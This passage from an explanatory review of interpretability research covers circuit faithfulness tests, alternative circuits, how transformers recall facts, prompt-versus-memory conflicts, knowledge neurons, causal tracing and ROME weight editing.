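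*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when single heads were removed on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and sometimes it more than replaced the lost effect. Some of it comes from the final layer normalisation. If removing a head makes the residual stream vector smaller, the normalisation divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Small sets of neurons also contribute, because they normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when the head is missing.

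It isn't clear why models repair themselves. Wang's group suspected that dropout during training was the cause. Rushing and Nanda point to evidence that each layer refines the current prediction, which would mean that later layers also tend to correct a damaged prediction.

Self-repair can make a component that the model normally relies on look unnecessary when it is removed, or even harmful if other components overcompensate. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring what the component adds directly to the logits in a run with nothing removed, or by removing its backups along with it.

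### Testing the interpretation

The tests above treat a circuit as a list of components, so they would give the same scores even if the descriptions of those components, such as "name mover", were wrong. Causal scrubbing, the test that showed that the simple account of induction heads was incomplete, also checks the descriptions. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to part of the model. An algorithm then finds activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and swaps them in.

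Redwood Research's example is a model that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. A fourth component, C, is supposed to be irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows these replacements:

- A's activation can come from the input (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
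- B's activation can't come from that input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. It has to come from an input whose second number is also greater than 3.
- D's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because both inputs contain at least one sufficiently large number in the first two places.
- C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows. If the model performs about as well as before, the hypothesis passes the test.

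A vague hypothesis can pass the test easily because it allows few replacements that could hurt the model's performance. Even a precise hypothesis can pass and be wrong. For example, the test can't distinguish between a component representing "greater than 3" and one representing "not greater than 3", since both descriptions divide the inputs into the same two groups. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

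An interpretation can also be tested by its predictions. Wang's group had concluded that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the repeated name's position and one about the name itself. They replaced the heads' output with output from sentences in which one or both signals differed. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other name's position, and *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The average error was only 7% of the normal logit difference.

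Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again before John hands something over, the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the original sentences. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

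### How six circuits did on formal tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. For independence, the model's performance without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to its normal performance. For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a randomly added edge usually does.

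The tests covered two circuits in compiled transformers and four in trained ones. Of those four, the induction circuit and the docstring circuit, which completes variable names in code documentation, come from small transformers. The other two come from GPT-2 Small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
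| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Both GPT-2 circuits failed every test. The indirect object circuit could lose about 20% of its edges, and the Greater-Than circuit about 50%, with little effect on faithfulness.

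However, these circuits are not arbitrary, since each was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. It was harder to judge whether they were necessary, because ablating either GPT-2 circuit with values from corrupted prompts did more damage than ablating the entire model the same way. Shi and colleagues therefore concluded that the amount of damage isn't enough to assess a circuit.

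### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits may do equally well on these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such circuits in a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to describe every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 such descriptions, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

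Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they have to do many things with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues note that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales would have to show why.

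In GPT-2, circuits with few edges in common can do the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that could do a task with all other edges set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges it had already found. On the indirect object task, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges both scored the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined set. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

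Removing either of the two circuits from the model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. A necessity test can therefore make a circuit look indispensable when a very different one would also work. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from self-repair, in which backup heads take over only after an ablation. They argue that these alternative circuits are already active in the undamaged model.

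Their smallest circuit is a reason for some caution about that conclusion. Its three edges lead from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 87% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and makes it less likely. In this circuit nothing reaches the head's queries and keys, so it would attend equally to every token, and might lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. In that case the circuit would solve the task in a way the full model doesn't. The path does matter in the full model, though. Removing any one of its edges left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

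Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's output also reduces the number of alternatives, but it doesn't make the circuit unique. In repeated runs of another search method, two circuits could overlap by as little as 6% when they only had to produce the right name. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the overlap was at least 34%.

### One task, several mechanisms

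A single circuit can also combine different mechanisms. Rai's group found one such circuit for a mixture of sums and questions about objects in boxes (entity binding). It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits for each task. When the researchers tested each separate circuit on the other task, the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12. Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity binding one and 2% in neither.

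The same thing could happen unnoticed within one task. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. A circuit found on one variant transferred to another if it did as well there as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for noise. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants, in three models:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
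|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. A circuit can score much lower on another variant of its task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the strongest evidence that a model handles two variants of the same task differently.

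### One circuit, several tasks

A circuit that works for every version of a task may still not be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours named in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

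A task's circuit consisted of the nodes that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. Each task had two such circuits, one made of attention heads and whole MLP layers and the other of single MLP neurons.

| Nodes | Search method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
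| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares how much accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's circuit is removed with how much it loses, on average, when another task's circuit is removed. A gap near zero means the task's own circuit matters no more to its accuracy than the other circuits do.

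Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, but they reveal little about any particular task. Most of them passed the necessity test, because removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds. But that test doesn't distinguish a component needed for addition from one needed for every task. Removing a circuit of neurons, by contrast, usually damages its own task far more than others, but different prompts for the same task mostly involve different neurons.

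Shared MLP layers explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start of the text. But removing the components found in only one circuit of a pair usually didn't have a task-specific effect either. The exception was addition, where removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

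The circuits that the two search methods found for the same task were less similar than the circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. But the main contrast between large components and neurons held for both methods, and it also held when Li and Subramani replaced ablated values with averages instead of zeros.

### Finer nodes, better groups and narrower claims

One response is to look for better nodes, because neurons are too variable. Features haven't solved the problem so far. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Some variation is expected when each prompt asks for a different fact, as in the science questions. Variation is harder to explain for addition, where one would hope for a common procedure.

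A more radical approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers set most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. These models take an extremely large amount of compute to train and run, and the researchers think the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly.

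Rai and colleagues instead suggest grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. The method separated mixtures of different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred, at least 87% of the prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant. In four of these pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced a similar split in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping by scores wasn't consistently better than grouping at random, so the method mostly detects the clearest differences.

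The simplest response is to claim less. Méloux's group suggest we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the model. Chen's group likewise recommend treating a circuit as one way the model can produce a behaviour, rather than as the mechanism behind it.

If a circuit is faithful, its components are enough to produce a behaviour on a certain kind of prompt, given a particular method of ablation. The circuit for both sums and boxes meets this standard, although it isn't a single mechanism. Faithfulness also doesn't show that the model uses only these components, that they serve only this task, or that anyone understands what they compute. Those claims need separate evidence, such as completeness tests, comparisons with other tasks, or a correct prediction like the one about repeating Mary's name.

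## Which components does a model use when it recalls a fact?

Most of the circuits described so far move or compare information that is already in the prompt. In factual recall, the answer has to come from the weights, so a complete circuit must also include the components that supply it. Experiments on older models traced a fairly consistent route from the subject's name to the answer, and much of that route reappears in newer models. But if the prompt suggests a different answer, its wording can determine which answer the model gives.

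### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva and colleagues illustrate their three-step account with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple". They tested the account on a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts, all of which it completed correctly.

Early MLP layers add information about the company at "Music", the last token of its name. To see what a subject's vector contained, the researchers multiplied it by the unembedding, as if it were the model's final vector, and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. This technique, called the logit lens, is approximate, especially in early layers. The researchers counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%, whereas the average of the name's token embeddings gave 4%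 in GPT-2. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the name's last token cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation has to travel from "is owned" to the final token, "by". Geva's group traced this movement with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. If $s_{ij}$ is the attention score that position *i* gives to position *j*, the attention weight becomes

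$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is −∞ for a blocked pair and 0 for any other. The blocked weight is then exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. The researchers blocked every head in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2, or five of GPT-J, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

Blocking the tokens outside the subject's name reduced the probability by 35–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the 60% drop from blocking the subject, so the final position seems to receive the relation first. The method can miss a connection because information may have moved to another token before the blocked layers. Blocking several layers at once makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

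In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers read the enriched vector at "Music" and add "Apple" at the final position. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output matched the model's final answer. This happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, and in at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just copying its most prominent word. They also depended on the earlier enrichment, since extractions fell by up to 50% when the researchers gave them the subject's vector from an early layer.

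For nearly a third of the prompts, the model answered correctly even though no attention layer had the right answer as its top token.

### Adding up partial answers

A model can reach the right answer even if none of its components does so alone. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could calculate how much of its direct effect on each logit came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They found four kinds of contribution:

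- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many countries, including the right one, by amounts that hardly depend on the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and make both kinds of contribution.
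- MLP layers at the final position promote many countries without favouring the right one.

The logits below are invented. The mixed head has two rows because its contributions come from different tokens.

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed head, from "Colosseum" | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed head, from "country" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
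| Relation head | 1.5 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

"Italy" is the only word that all five rows promote, though it isn't the highest entry in any of them. If these four words were the whole vocabulary, "Italy" would get a probability of 81%. The subject head alone would give it 34% and "Rome" 56%.

This changes the role of the relation in the three-step account. Geva's group say the final position uses the relation to query the subject for the relevant attribute. In Pythia, however, subject heads promote the same attributes whichever relation the prompt mentions. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. The relation therefore contributes partly by raising the logits of suitable answers, without affecting what the subject heads extract.

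The table also shows that the choice of metric can hide half of the mechanism. The logit of "Italy" is 2.6 higher than that of the wrong answer "Spain". The two contributions from the subject account for +3.0 of this difference and the three from the relation for −0.4, so a search with this metric would probably discard the relation head. The logit of "Italy" is also 2.6 higher than that of "Rome", but here the relation contributes +3.3 and the subject −0.7. Chughtai and colleagues criticise the use of the logit difference in the indirect object task for the same reason.

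They used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, although early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

The account may help explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The model recalls B by enriching the tokens of A and extracting B from them. Training on "A is B" strengthens this process but does not train the reverse one, which would have to start from the tokens of B.

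### Circuits for kinds of knowledge

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, applied automated circuit search to recall. They used ACDC on GPT-2 Medium to find one circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge, such as the languages of countries. For each edge *e* they calculated

$$S(e) = \log p(o \mid s, r) - \log p_{\setminus e}(o \mid s, r)$$

where *p* is the probability of the right answer *o* given subject *s* and relation *r*, and $p_{\setminus e}$ is the same probability with the edge set to zero. The circuits had between 92 and 573 edges, a small fraction of the model's total.

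They then ran each circuit alone, on the facts they had used to find it and on new ones. Each score is the share of prompts for which the right answer was among the top ten predicted tokens.

| Kind of knowledge | Edges | Circuit, original facts | Full model, new facts | Circuit, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
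| Capital of a country | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | 334 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The full model averaged 0.98 on the original facts, and the circuits kept about three quarters of that performance. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the new facts, which shows that the selected edges matter. But the circuits varied widely, and the one for fruit lost most of the model's performance.

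Surprisingly, some circuits did better than the whole model on new facts. Yao's group suggests that the removed components had been adding noise, but the test may instead be too easy. A circuit that promoted every common language, as a relation head might, would often put the right one in the top ten without looking up anything about the country. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

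The group also traced how the 24-layer model recalls that France's official language is French. One head in layer 14 attends to the relation and promotes words such as "language". Another, which they call a mover head, attends to "France". Both feed into the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" becomes the top token at the final position.

Researchers disagreed about what heads like this mover carry. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats recall as a function applied to an argument. On this view, heads bring the name "France" to the final position and a later MLP turns it into "French". Yao and colleagues found that the mover head's output already contained "French", while the probability of "France" at the final position stayed near zero. So in this example the head extracts the attribute, as Geva's group had proposed. But the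 answer rose gradually through the early and middle layers, and the MLP helped make it the top prediction, which fits the additive account better than a single late extraction.

Yao's group also used the circuits to study wrong answers. Given "The official currency of Malaysia is called", the model built up evidence for both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" before layer 15, where a mover head selected the wrong one. The model can therefore have the right information and still give a false answer. This one detailed case doesn't show how many false answers arise this way.

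When the prompt included a worked example, such as "The comparative form of small is smaller", new heads appeared in the circuit that attended to the example and behaved like induction heads. Removing them reduced the model's score from 62 to 33 on comparatives and from 35 to 23 on people's occupations. Removing random heads reduced the scores only to 58 and 32. Part of the circuit may therefore depend on the surrounding text even when a prompt asks for a stored fact.

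### Do newer models use the same route?

All the results above come from models released by 2023. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main experiments on 17 models. They damaged the subject's embedding and measured how much restoring one component's output helped the model recall the fact. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers at the subject's last token mattered most, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more.

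The evidence for this exception is mixed. Restoring those attention layers helped a lot, but leaving them damaged while restoring everything else at that position did little harm. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a weakness in the second test. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. The results again pointed to early attention in the Qwen models.

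*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found two important sites in every language model it examined: the early layers at the subject's tokens, and the middle and late layers at the end of the prompt. In LLaVA-type models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model, only the later site was active when the subject appeared as a picture. The study attributes this to the models' inability to use the early MLP layers that handle the same subject when its name is written out. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites for pictures too.

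Newer evidence also suggests that heads bring the relation to the point where the answer appears. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) recorded what each head added just before the model produced the second name in a sentence. They trained a linear classifier on these values to identify which of five relations, such as parent and child, connected the names. With only five training examples of each relation, it was right about 90% of the time in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifier used only what the heads had read from the last token of the first name, so much of the information about the relation must come from other tokens. These results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose the answer.

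### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A prompt can contain a false answer that the model could copy. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used prompts containing the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. A model should answer "Warsaw" if it relies on its weights and "London" if it relies on the prompt.

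Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the same conflict with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small preferred the false answer 96% of the time. Two heads strongly counteracted this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, rather than by promoting "Apple". One was L10H7, the copy-suppressing head that also appears in the indirect object circuit. Multiplying the two heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three attention weights raised the share from 30% to 50%.

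These heads evidently suppress copying in general, whether or not the statement is true, rather than supporting factual recall. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a 2025 re-examination by Campregher, Chen and colleagues, tested this by putting the true answer in the first sentence. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced correct answers. But multiplying their attention by ten reduced correct answers to below 70% in both models, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also".

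Many of the prompts were also poor tests of recall. In 62% of those used for GPT-2, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does when the question is who made it. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Much of the apparent recovery of facts was therefore probably copying from another part of the prompt. The gap between the two kinds of prompt was much smaller in Pythia. On prompts without the answer in the name, strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

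Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also found that GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts even without the false statement. For many of the rest, the model may have had no stored fact to compete with that statement. The main results still held after they removed the faulty prompts. But turning the second sentence into a question raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as changing the heads had. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads they found were less specialised, and adjusting the strongest ones raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

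A head's role can reverse when the prompt changes. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed individual heads from Gemma-2b on questions about capitals. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of a false answer supported by a single sentence in the prompt. When a coherent paragraph supported the false answer instead, removing either of two of these heads made it less likely. For one head, the effect of removal on the false answer's probability changed from +0.13 to −0.17.

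Li and colleagues also found that the effects of removing several heads did not simply add up. With the supporting paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it to only 0.14. This is compatible with additive recall, because removing a head also changes what later components contribute.

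*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the broadest recent study, covers 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally relied more on stored answers. Smaller models often followed the prompt because they had no stored answer, and some could not name the author of any book in the test. Further training after the initial stage made Qwen3 models rely more on the prompt on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 rely more on stored answers.

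The prompt's wording had some of the largest effects on whether a model gave its stored answer or copied the false one. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the share of stored answers by as much as 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of copied answers from 29% to 93%, but the same passage lowered it in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. A circuit found with one prompt template may therefore miss the components that determine whether a model recalls or copies under another.

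Across model families, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the logit lens, applied at the end of the prompt, clearly separated the stored and copied answers only in the second half of the network. This fits the earlier finding that the answer reaches the final position late, although the logit lens may miss information that earlier layers represent in another form.

### Where the answer comes from

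Suppose we know the circuit a model uses to recall which country the Colosseum is in, and we replace the name with "the Alhambra". We can predict that early layers will add attributes at the end of the name, that attention heads will bring in the relation, and that the contributions will add up at the final position. But we can't predict the answer, "Spain", without running the model, because the circuit doesn't explain how the early layers get the attribute from the name. We know only that a vector for the name goes in and a vector containing facts about the Alhambra comes out. With an induction head, we can predict the answer for any token from its rule alone.

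The heads may also supply some of the answer. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's, Geva's group found a head whose OV circuit had the right answer among its ten largest entries for one of the subject's tokens. These associations were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2, and the most frequently involved heads held hundreds each. Such an entry can be read directly from the weights, but like the one linking "Israel" to "nes", it records a single association, so we can't learn anything from it about another landmark. The recall circuit doesn't provide even a table like this for the early MLP layers.

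## Does finding the components that matter for a fact show where it is stored?

Many researchers have assumed that it does, by an argument with three steps:

1. Restoring a component's output in a damaged run brings back the right answer.
2. The component's weights therefore hold the fact.
3. Changing those weights should therefore change the fact, and a successful change confirms that the fact was there.

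The experiments support the opening claim fairly well, at least for groups of layers. The two inferences from it are much weaker.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP layers store facts came partly from their formula. Without biases, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the list of input weights of neuron *i*, $v_i$ is the list of its output weights, and *f* is the nonlinearity. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called these keys and values (they are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads). If the input matches a neuron's key, the neuron becomes active and adds its value to the residual stream.

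They tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were in the wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows.

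The researchers read the values by multiplying them by the unembedding. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that came next in the neuron's most activating passage up to 3.5% of the time. This rate is low, but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

So the neurons resemble memories, but of patterns in text, and the model uses many at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron's value. Even if an MLP layer is a memory, a fact doesn't necessarily have its own entry in it.

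### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such entries in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored each neuron at the position of the blank by

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and *P* is the probability of "Dublin". This is integrated gradients again, but with only one neuron changing, the integral is simply $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. The score therefore estimates how much probability the model would lose if we set that neuron to zero.

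"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored highly across most rewordings of a fact, an average of 4.13 per fact. The paper adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five, so the small number is not a finding. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons", compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

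Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so most of it remained. Doubling their activation raised the probability by 31%. To edit a fact, Dai's group subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

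In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". By the measures used for facts, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers. But suppressing these neurons changed BERT's choice between the singular and plural word in at most 5.2% of cases. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, though that word can go with a singular noun and just occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge. Their results are compatible with the view that a fact consists of such patterns, but the search evidently doesn't pick out anything specific to facts.

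### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked at the subject's name instead of the position of the answer. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,000 facts that it knew. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, save every internal vector. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The probability fell to 8.5%.
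3. Repeat the corrupted run, but put one saved vector back and let the later layers respond to it.

Most patching experiments described so far put corrupted values into a clean run to test which components are necessary for the answer. Causal tracing does the reverse, putting clean values into a corrupted run to test which components are enough to restore the answer.

Restoring the vector at the last token of the name after layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. This vector contains everything the earlier layers have added, so we can't tell from this result which of them added the useful part. Meng's group therefore also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last token of the name, ten MLP layers raised the probability by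 up to 6.6 points, and ten attention layers by only 1.6. The evidence for MLP layers is therefore about groups of ten, roughly a fifth of the model's layers.

Even a large effect wouldn't show that the restored layers store the fact. Suppose one MLP layer turns the tokens of "Space Needle" into an internal code for the tower, and a later layer turns this code into "Seattle". Restoring the earlier layer's output brings back the answer because the later layer receives the code again, even though the earlier layer's weights contain nothing about Seattle.

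The result can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for such experiments, reports that tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so at most one of these layers can be where the fact is stored, unless the model has several copies of it and the wording affects which one it uses.

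### Editing a single matrix

Meng's group then tested the weights directly with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method that moved the Space Needle to Paris. It changes the second matrix *W* of one MLP layer. Here the key $k_*$ is the average neuron activity at the end of the subject's name, and the value $v_*$ is a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

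The matrix *C* records how active the neurons are, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that map $k_*$ to $v_*$, the edited weight matrix changes the outputs for other keys the least.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and outputs a single number. Let *W* be (2, 1) and the key (1, 1), so that the output is 3, and suppose we want 8. The first neuron is usually more active, so let *C* have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (¼, 1), Λ is (8 − 3)/1.25 = 4, and the edit adds (1, 4) to the matrix. The new matrix, (3, 5), gives 8. The first neuron's weight changes less because the layer's outputs for other text depend on it more.

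Suppose instead that *W* had been (0, 0), so that it held nothing. Λ would be 8/1.25 = 6.4, the edit would add (1.6, 6.4), and the output would again be 8. The formula inserts the new value whether or not the matrix held the old fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

ROME worked well as an editing method. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. An edit succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The false answer should also be more probable when the prompt is rephrased, but the true answer should remain more probable for similar subjects.

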